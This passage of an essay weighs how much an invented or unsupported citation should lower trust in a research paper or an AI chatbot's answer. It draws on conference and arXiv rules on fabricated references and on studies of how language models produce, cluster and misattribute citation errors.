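The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". It gave the example of an author who gives a model a partial description of a real paper and asks for a formatted reference. The example is realistic, since the lawyers in *Concord* described almost exactly this mistake. The board is also right that the papers' findings could still be true, because an invented reference does not make an experiment fail. But it did not say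 whether the authors should face any consequences.

### For and against rejecting the paper

In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) criticised the board for this. She argued that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so readers should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result. In her view, authors who let a model handle their references without checking either do not know that models make things up or do not care enough about getting the facts right. She concluded that machine-learning researchers do not care enough, because they do know. She also wrote that authors will keep taking the risk if organisers tolerate invented references.

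She considered it irrelevant how likely the paper's conclusions are to be correct, given the bad reference. Her argument is therefore mainly for a penalty, and she was more concerned with future rules than with the 2025 papers. She thought it mattered little whether NeurIPS let those authors correct their references or retract their papers.

Her comparison with invented results is the weaker part. A typical machine-learning paper depends on the experiments it reports, and an invented reference in its survey of earlier work doesn't affect them. In a literature review, however, the references are the evidence. According to Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. The publisher said in its notice that it no longer had confidence in the book. With more than half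 of the references in doubt, the retraction was a sound judgment about the content as well as a punishment.

A commenter on Jessica's post suggested a third explanation, that many researchers regard citations as a formality and are happy to leave them to a model. This would not excuse them, but if they take more care over their data than over their references, an invented reference reveals little about their experiments. Jessica described a friend who had given a model a complete and correct reference list and asked only for formatting changes. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors.

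Rejecting such papers is also a crude way to remove false results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main result holds up in 80% of accepted papers but only 65% of those with a bad reference. Rejecting all 51 affected papers would remove about 18 wrong results and 33 right ones. Neither Jessica nor the NeurIPS board offered real figures, and without them nobody can say how much a bad reference should lower a reader's confidence in a paper's results.

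Another commenter proposed that organisers reject the paper but let the authors correct and resubmit it, with the burden on them to remove doubts about the rest. He thought an expert witness caught citing invented sources should carry a similar burden. This compromise seems better than permanent rejection because it still penalises the authors but gives reviewers a chance to look at the results again.

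### The rules that followed

ICLR had taken a stricter position before the NeurIPS board made its statement. ACL and arXiv acted later, and NeurIPS tightened its rules for its 2026 conference.

| Institution | Rule or decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, an AI conference | Invented references violate its code of ethics | Rejection of every paper with a confirmed case, with an appeal |
| ACL, a conference on language and computing | Organisers found over 100 accepted papers for 2026 that cited non-existent work | Rejection, after which authors may use the normal resubmission process |
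| NeurIPS | Its 2026 handbook makes invented citations a violation of its code of conduct | Penalties may include revoking a paper's publication status |
| arXiv, a repository for papers that may not have had peer review | Applies to "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check AI output | A one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper first |

ICLR announced in November 2025 that it would take "punitive measures" against authors who broke its AI policies. To find invented references, its organisers used software that compared every reference with several databases and a web search. The software produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR (2026) therefore had at least three people look at each paper with flagged references. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without a full review, for violations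 of every kind and not only invented references.

This care matters more when imposing a penalty than when lowering one's trust, because a reader who wrongly doubts a citation can look again later and change their mind, while an author whose paper is wrongly rejected may miss the conference.

ICLR also ran software to detect AI-written text, but did not reject papers on its results alone, because such detectors are often wrong. An invented reference is much easier to prove, so organisers who worry about careless use of AI in general end up punishing the one sign of it they can demonstrate. An author whose model invented a plausible but false sentence about a real paper will usually go unpunished.

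ACL gave a reason closer to the maxim. Its organisers wrote that authors who fabricate a citation compromise "the integrity of the entire document", and that invented references spread as other people copy them. The risk of spreading is a good reason to remove the reference, but that only requires deleting one line. Reviewers had already judged these papers worth publishing, and the organisers did not claim that any of the results were wrong. Their reasoning therefore supports a penalty better than it supports disbelieving the papers.

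Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, made the broadest claim. He says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* that incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is close to Starkie's presumption about perjurers, but it concerns carelessness rather than lying.

If Dietterich means that everything in the paper is probably false, he is almost certainly wrong, as the mostly real reference lists in the NeurIPS papers suggest. He has a stronger case if he means that readers should no longer accept anything on the authors' word alone. As in the asylum cases, the damage would then depend on what else supports each claim. A reader can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author, but has to rely on the authors' honesty and care for a table of experimental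 results unless they have released their code and data or someone else has repeated the work.

In the thread announcing the policy, Dietterich (2026) reminded authors that each of them takes full responsibility for everything in a paper they sign. The ban could therefore reach people who never touched the reference list. It would make little sense as a discount on their other work, because one co-author's carelessness is weak evidence about papers that the others write with different colleagues. It makes more sense as a deterrent, since it gives every co-author a reason to check the references.

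### When a penalty need not track the truth

The clearest example of a pure penalty comes from another AI conference, ICML, where some authors must review other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of these reviewers had broken its rules on using language models when reviewing other papers. Letting a chatbot write a review is no reason to think that a theorem in the reviewer's own paper is false, and the organisers did not need to believe it was to justify the rejections.

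A penalty works by giving authors more to lose from carelessness than they save. Suppose that checking a reference list takes an hour, that an unchecked list has a 5% chance of containing an invented reference, and that organisers catch half of these. An author who skips the check then has a 2.5% chance of getting caught. If the only consequence is a ten-minute correction, skipping the check saves an hour and loses 15 seconds on average. If the consequence is a rejection that the author would work 200 hours to avoid, the average loss is equivalent to five hours. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if the author would work at least 40 hours to avoid the penalty. Having to resubmit a paper and wait months for new reviews may well be enough.

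None of these numbers depends on whether the paper's conclusions are true. So the NeurIPS board could be right that an invented reference does not invalidate a paper, and Jessica could be right that organisers should reject it. The case for deterrence has also become stronger as fabricated references have become more common. Tay cites a study of biomedical papers that found them in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

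Penalizing someone for a bad citation often harms other people in ways that giving the document less weight does not. The law firm Duane Morris describes a class action in which a federal magistrate judge struck a lawyer's motion without leave to refile, ordered the lawyer to pay $250 and referred the matter to a disciplinary committee. Because of these sanctions, the judge also found that the lawyer could not adequately represent the class and barred another motion to approve the settlement. The case ended in January 2026 with an agreed dismissal. The class members, who had not written the motion, lost the chance to have that settlement approved through their lawyer.

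A penalty can also affect authors unequally. A commenter on Jessica's post quoted an email from AISTATS, a smaller conference, which had caught some authors using AI to write their reviews. The conference lowered the decision on each of their papers by one level. A paper chosen for special attention became an ordinary poster, so its authors could still present it, while 15 papers that would have been posters were rejected.

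Rules like these will probably reduce the number of invented references, because authors can now run free software that finds most of them. But a clean reference list will then be weaker evidence that anyone read the papers on it, since a careless author can quickly delete whatever the software flags and leave in real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. The penalty may therefore make it harder for readers to tell careful papers from careless ones.

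A reader who finds a bad citation in a chatbot's answer, unlike a judge or an organiser, has almost no reason to discard the other eleven claims as a deterrent. Ignoring one answer will not penalise the model or make it check its sources next time, although a complaint to the developer might have some effect. Whether to discard the other claims depends on how likely they are to be false.

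## What a bad citation predicts in an AI answer

A bad citation should lower a reader's trust in the other eleven claims only if whatever caused it could also have caused errors in them. In the NeurIPS papers, one bad reference made others in the same paper far more likely, probably because some authors had let a model write their references and most had not. That difference doesn't exist inside a chatbot's answer, because one system wrote all of it. If errors cluster in an answer, it must be for other reasons, such as an obscure subject or a misread page.

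In an early study, *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into short single facts and had people check them against Wikipedia. One system, PerplexityAI, searched the web and cited what it found. It gave a citation for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, so the presence of a citation gave essentially no evidence that a sentence was supported.

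That system is now more than three years old, and the figures show only whether a sentence had a citation. A reader who finds a bad citation needs to know how often claims with bad citations are false.

### Scoring the citation and the claim separately

The closest recent evidence comes from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions. Three openly available models answered the questions using ten biomedical databases, and Jeong audited the 4,863 citations they produced. A language model read the title and abstract of each cited paper and judged whether the paper supported the claim. Jeong found no detectable association between a citation pointing to the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer rested on evidence.

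In one of Jeong's examples, an answer about mRNA vaccines said that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, and cited a paper by its PubMed number. That number belonged to an eye-disease study that never mentions a vaccine. But the efficacy figure was roughly right, and the answer named the right trial. Only the PubMed number was wrong, much as only the title and authors were wrong in the *Concord* footnote.

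Jeong warns that failing to find an association does not prove there is none. The labels were also noisy, which can hide a real association. Two language models agreed fairly well on which citations pointed to the wrong paper (a kappa of 0.755, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed much less with a person who was not a medical expert (0.29 and 0.51).

A better measurement would judge each claim twice, as a judging model does in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports. The model first decides whether the cited source alone supports the claim, then whether the claim is true given all the available evidence. A citation can therefore be bad even if other sources confirm the claim. Counting the true and false claims with good citations and with bad ones would be enough to calculate r, the correlation between a bad citation and a false claim. Current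 counts of this kind are hard to find, so r has no firm value.

The correlation between bad citations and false claims could be small and still matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16% of citations are bad, and that 5% of claims with good citations are false compared with 10% of claims with bad ones. A claim with a bad citation is then twice as likely to be false, but r is only about 0.08. A study of a few hundred claims could easily miss a correlation of that size.

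### Whether false claims come in groups

More data exist on false claims alone. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) marks where each error occurs in 4,000 AI answers to questions in Arabic. It contains 2,419 errors in 1,789 answers, and 396 of those answers have more than one, with an average of 2.6 each. If the errors had fallen at random, about 494 answers would have had more than one, with an average of 2.2 each.

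These counts give a rough value for r. The 396 answers contain 1,026 errors, which form at least 864 pairs within the same answer. If every answer made ten claims, each would contain 45 pairs, or 180,000 across the collection. The chance that both claims in a pair are false would then be at least 0.48%. The base error rate would be 6.0%, so if errors were independent, that chance would be 0.37%. The formula from the start then gives an r of at least 0.02. At r = 0.02, one error raises the chance that another claim is false from 6% to about 8%.

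The true figure is probably higher than this minimum. The counts do not show whether a few answers had very many errors, and the annotators may have marked a long false passage as a single error. The calculation also assumes ten claims. Still, it gives no sign of the strong clustering needed to support the maxim.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) marked each fact in an answer as supported or unsupported, then measured whether an unsupported fact made later ones more likely to be unsupported. It found a small positive correlation between one fact and the next, and almost none between facts further apart. Errors in the first sentence also did not spread through the rest of the answer. A reader who finds a false claim therefore has the most reason to check the claim next to it.

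This measure leaves out the kind of clustering that produced r in the example of careful and careless sources. It compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so an entirely wrong answer adds nothing to the correlation. If some answers are mostly right and others mostly wrong, the measure can be close to zero even though a single error is strong evidence about which kind of answer the reader has.

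In the 2023 biographies, all three systems also made more errors towards the end. Chen and colleagues found the same in lists of references that models wrote from memory, where accuracy was highest for the first two and then dropped sharply. Longer lists were also less accurate. The base version of Qwen3-30B, for example, got 57.1% of titles right when asked for five references at a time and 32.5% when asked for fifteen.

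*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that standard accuracy measures treat the claims in an answer as independent, although earlier studies often found that errors increase as the text goes on. Even a long answer that begins soundly often has an error near the end, so a late error is weaker evidence against the early claims than an early error is against the later ones.

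### Subjects the model barely knows

The main cause of clustering is probably the subject of the question. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 suggest five papers on each of twenty computing topics without searching the web, and checked all 100 by hand. Of these references, 15 were completely correct, 17 matched no known paper, and 68 pointed to real papers but got some details wrong.

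Accuracy rose steeply with a paper's citation count, which Niimi uses as a rough guide to how often the paper appeared in the training data. Among the papers that existed, accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. The relationship changed at around 90 citations, and accuracy levelled off near 1,200, above which the model reproduced references almost word for word.

A model that has seen little about a subject is likely to get more than the references wrong. In the 2023 biographies, the share of ChatGPT's facts that Wikipedia supported dropped from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Suppose that half of a system's answers were about the best-known people and half about the most obscure. The correlation (r) between errors in two facts from the same answer would be about 0.41, and one false fact would raise the chance that another fact in the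 same answer was false from the base rate of 52% to about 72%.

Those groups are extreme and the system is old, but the mechanism should be general. An invented paper about a rare disease is evidence against whatever else the model wrote about that disease from memory. It is much weaker evidence against a paragraph on blood pressure in the same answer, because the model's training data will have included thousands of documents on that subject.

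Readers usually know when they have asked about something obscure, though, and should already trust the answer less. If they then find an error caused by that obscurity, they should not lower their trust again for the same reason, just as with the witness who watched from across a dark street. The bad citation is more informative when the reader did not know the subject was obscure.

Search does not remove this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their three search-enabled models got every detail right in 60–68% of references to highly cited papers, but in only 23–39% of references to papers from 2025 and 2026. The models had searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failing to search cannot explain the gap. If one citation to recent work is bad, it makes sense to check the other citations to recent work in the same answer before those to highly cited papers.

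### Errors inside one reference

Citation errors cluster most clearly within a single reference. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the title was wrong in 71% of references with a wrong author, but the author was wrong in only 33% of references with a wrong title, because many title errors were small differences in wording or formatting. Authors were wrong or missing in 8.9% of references and titles in 19.4%. The version of the formula for unequal rates gives a correlation (r) of about 0.41 between author and title errors.

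This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that a classifier trained to detect errors in one part of a reference worked no better than chance on the others, but their accuracy figures show that errors in different parts do occur together. When they asked the model Qwen2.5-32B for five references at a time, it got the authors right in 16.0% of them, the title in 45.8%, the year in 43.0%, the venue in 39.8%, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper, in 54.9%. If these had been independent, about 0.7% of references would have been right in every part. The actual share was 10.5%, about fifteen times as many.

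A likely explanation is that each part of a citation depends on a different piece of memory, but all of them depend on how well known the paper is. The model recalls a famous paper's title, authors and year, and gets all three wrong for an obscure one. Niimi found that the model learned titles and first authors first, needed many more repetitions to learn venues and issue numbers, and hardly learned publication years at all. A wrong year is therefore a very ordinary error for a model working from memory, while a wrong title is a sign that the model had barely learned the paper.

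Of the 1,372 references with at least one error in Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 65% had only one or two wrong details. The model had clearly copied several details from a different paper in just 14 of the 1,372. The authors, venue and year were the most useful details to check, because when all three were right the reference almost always described the intended paper.

A corrupted citation of this kind is a reason to check the other references, since the same process wrote them. It also counts against the sentence it supports if the model wrote both from the same poor memory, but not if the model read the paper, stated the finding and then garbled the reference. The reader can rarely tell which happened, because the finished answer looks the same either way.

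### Invented web addresses

Deep research agents run many searches in sequence and then write a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested two of them alongside eight models that search and answer in one step. Among the agents' web addresses, 10.7% were apparently invented, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent, which was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave about 113 addresses per question, and 3.5% for OpenAI's, which gave about 41.

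The researchers counted a web address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. A real page that the archive had never copied would count as invented too, so some of these rates may be too high. Readers can also use the archive to check whether a dead link once worked. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had, and a page's disappearance is hardly evidence against the claim it supported.

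Four of OpenAI's simpler search models, including GPT-4.1, apparently invented all of their dead links. The researchers think these models may write addresses that do not come from their search results, but could not see inside the systems to confirm this. If so, an invented address suggests that the model did not take the claim from a page it had found. The same doubt would apply to every other claim in the answer whose address the model might have written the same way, but not to claims whose links open to a page that states the fact.

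Developers can largely remove broken links as a warning sign. When researchers gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links, the share of its links that did not work dropped from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool tests only whether a page exists, so the model could still misdescribe the pages it links to.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Unsupported citations are now much more common than invented ones in some systems. In Jeong's audit, only 0.7% of citations did not exist. One judging model rated 15.9% of the real ones as not supporting the claim and 46.7% as supporting it only in part. A second model rated 10.6% as not supporting it.

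By the first judge's count, a reader who picked one of these citations at random would have had about a 16.5% chance of getting a bad one. Confirming that the paper existed would have lowered that chance to 15.9%. Jeong calls this kind of check "false comfort". It takes a minute but barely helps here, because nearly every bad citation passes it.

The first judge found that 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations, 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 56.7% of GLM-5.1's did not support their claims, though the GLM-5.1 figure comes from only 97 citations. The judges mostly read abstracts, which might make a paper look less relevant than it is. A second reading of 149 citations against the full papers found that 16.1% did not support their claims, so relying on abstracts probably did not distort the overall rate much.

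*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the sources that commercial research agents cite and reports factual accuracy of 39–59% for agents built on OpenAI models and 45–49% for Google's. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 69% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%. The companies whose agents cited more sources tended to have lower accuracy. The paper suggests that a model combining many passages at once starts to attach facts to the wrong passages, but with only three companies compared, many other differences could explain the pattern. If the paper's explanation is right, the fault would affect most of a long report, since most of its paragraphs combine several sources.

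Misreadings can also be biased in one direction. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how six AI systems describe existing papers when someone asks whether a research question is still open. The systems tended to exaggerate how close the papers came to answering it. When given the papers to read, they claimed 38 times that a paper was a near match for the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. An error like this should make a reader doubt the answer's descriptions of other papers much more than the rest of the answer, because the same tendency would have shaped all of those descriptions.

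Even then, the main conclusion was often still right. Depending on the system, 58–90% of the wrong near-match claims appeared alongside an acknowledgement that the question was open. A reader who rejected the whole answer because it misdescribed a paper would have rejected that acknowledgement too.

The systems were fairly good at catching these errors when they checked their own work. They rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 right ones, so 64% of the 14 remaining claims were right, up from 32% before the check. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that it is worth asking a system to compare a specific claim with a specific paper, even though the same system wrote the claim.

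### When models agree

A reader without time to look anything up might ask several chatbots the same question and see which citations they share. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested how well this works. Ten models without web search produced references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, with three runs of each prompt. Naser looked up all 69,557 citations in three databases.

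| Who produced the title | Share that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| One model | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| One model, in one run out of three | 28.6% |
| One model, in two or three runs | 88.9% |

The odds were about 5 to 1 against a title being real when only one model produced it, and about 22 to 1 in favour when three or more did. Naser's explanation is that a real paper has left traces in the training data, so different models and runs repeatedly produce its title, while an invented title depends on chance and is seldom repeated.

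The table probably exaggerates the difference between real and invented papers. A title had to match the database closely to count as real, and 58.3% of the titles that failed were near misses. When Naser had another model look up 75 of these on the web, 71 were real papers. A slightly misworded title is also unlikely to recur in another model's answer, so many of the titles in the first row were corrupted citations rather than fabricated ones. The ten models' overall failure rates ran from 11.4% to 56.8% under the strict rule, but from 9.3% to 23.8% when near misses counted as real.

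Some prompts also gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose five. If the agreement figures include those prompts, they are too high, because models choosing from the same list will tend to agree on papers that exist. The failure rates give some reason to suspect that they do. When the models had to recall references unaided, 55.0% of references to classic papers and 74.1% of references to recent ones failed, but the failure rate for the whole set was only 41.7%. The whole set must therefore include much easier prompts, or one of the figures is wrong.

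Naser also left out the largest models and those designed for extended reasoning, so the percentages could be quite different for the systems that many people now use.

Even with accurate figures, agreement among three runs of one model would be only limited corroboration, because all three depend on the same training. Recurrence shows that the model is drawing on something stable and did not make the title up on the spot, which is useful to know because titles invented that way are the main danger. But a stable memory can be false. *DECK* (2026), a classification of AI errors, has a category of "entrenched" errors, in which a model consistently and confidently repeats a common misconception. Running the question again would make such an error look more reliable.

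Two different models are more independent than two runs of one, but they have learned from much of the same text. Naser measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of titles both produced by the number either produced. Most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same company and generation, scored 0.54, so their agreement is closer to repetition than to independent corroboration.

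Agreement between models can be contaminated, as confessions can. If an invented reference gets into published papers, models that train on those papers or find them in a search may all cite it. Their agreement would show only that their answers drew on the same mistake. Fabricated references are becoming more common in the literature, so agreement may be weaker evidence in future than it was in this audit.

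The papers that several models agree on also tend to be famous. The real papers that the ten models cited had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. About one in six of the titles that only one model produced was real. A reader who kept only shared citations would lose these real papers, which may be the ones a specialist most wants.

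The larger limit is that three models can all name the same real paper when it does not support the claim. The audit tested only whether the papers existed. In a system like those in Jeong's study, where over 99% of citations already exist, agreement between models would remove almost none of the bad citations.

### False claims with a citation attached

A citation can also mislead the AI system. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, collected about 82,000 false statements, for example that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. They gave three models some of these statements alone and some with an invented attribution, such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that". They chose the attributed source at random or to suit the topic. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each response contained false information.

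| Model | No citation | Random citation | Citation that suits the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

All three models gave false responses more often when the statement came with a citation, and the effect was largest for GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the three. Irrelevant sources seem to have increased false responses more than relevant ones did, but that may be an artefact of the judging. The judge, GPT-4.1, could not look sources up, so it sometimes marked a response as false because the attribution was implausible, as when a response credited the Pew Research Center with natural-science research. Random citations would have produced more such attributions.

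GPT-4.1's judgments were also right only 75.2% of the time on a separate test. If its errors were equally common in every column, they would have made the differences look smaller. The increase for GPT-4o-mini, almost 40 percentage points, is too large for judging errors to explain easily. But the models tested are small or old, so current systems may be harder to fool.

The experiment suggests one way a bad citation could lead to other errors. A model that searches the web may find a page where a false claim has an impressive reference, accept the claim and build on it. Everything in the answer that came from that page is then doubtful. A model also works from the text it has already written, so an invented citation early in an answer might make it more likely to elaborate on the false claim. But the finding that errors hardly affect more than the next fact suggests that this effect is usually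 small.

### What readers notice

All of this assumes a reader has found a bad citation, which is unusual. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Before they had guidance on what to look for, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of invented content. They caught wrong citation details only by chance, as when one expert saw a mistake in their own name. Given a list of possible errors, five of the ten found wrong citation details.

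The experts may have done better the second time partly because they were looking again, and ten people is a very small group. But they were specialists reading to judge the answers. Ordinary readers, who just want the answer, would presumably notice less.

An answer in which nobody has noticed a bad citation is only slightly more reassuring than one nobody has read. Suppose that 16% of citations are bad, that errors are independent, and that a reader without a checklist notices one bad citation in five. About 68% of answers with twelve citations would look clean to that reader, but only about 12% of all twelve-citation answers would have no bad citations. The answers that looked clean would contain an average of 1.6 bad citations.

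The errors people notice are also an unrepresentative sample. An expert who recognises a mistake in her own name has found it in the part of the subject she knows best. If the model makes fewer errors on well-known work, which is also the work experts tend to know, then they probably miss more errors elsewhere than they find.

The expert study recorded what people noticed but didn't measure how much they trusted the answers. To measure trust, researchers could show people the same answer with relevant citations, irrelevant ones or none, and ask how much they believe each claim before and after opening a source. They could then reveal one error and see how much belief in the other claims drops. Mock jurors who heard a witness contradict herself thought her less accurate, less honest and less likable. One error might similarly lower readers' opinion of a chatbot overall, but mock jurors' reactions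 to a person are weak evidence of that.

It is easier to estimate how much one bad citation *should* change a reader's opinion of the whole system. Differences between the ten models in Naser's audit explain about 5.5% of the variation in whether a citation failed. If a reader doesn't know which of the ten models they are using, r for two citations from that model is therefore about 0.055. One failed citation would then raise the chance that the next one fails from 41.7% to about 45%.

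One error is therefore weak evidence of whether a system is good or bad, even though the best and worst of these models were far apart. Ten checks would be much stronger evidence. Under the strict rule, the best model, GPT-5-mini, would fail about one of the ten, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, would fail nearly six.
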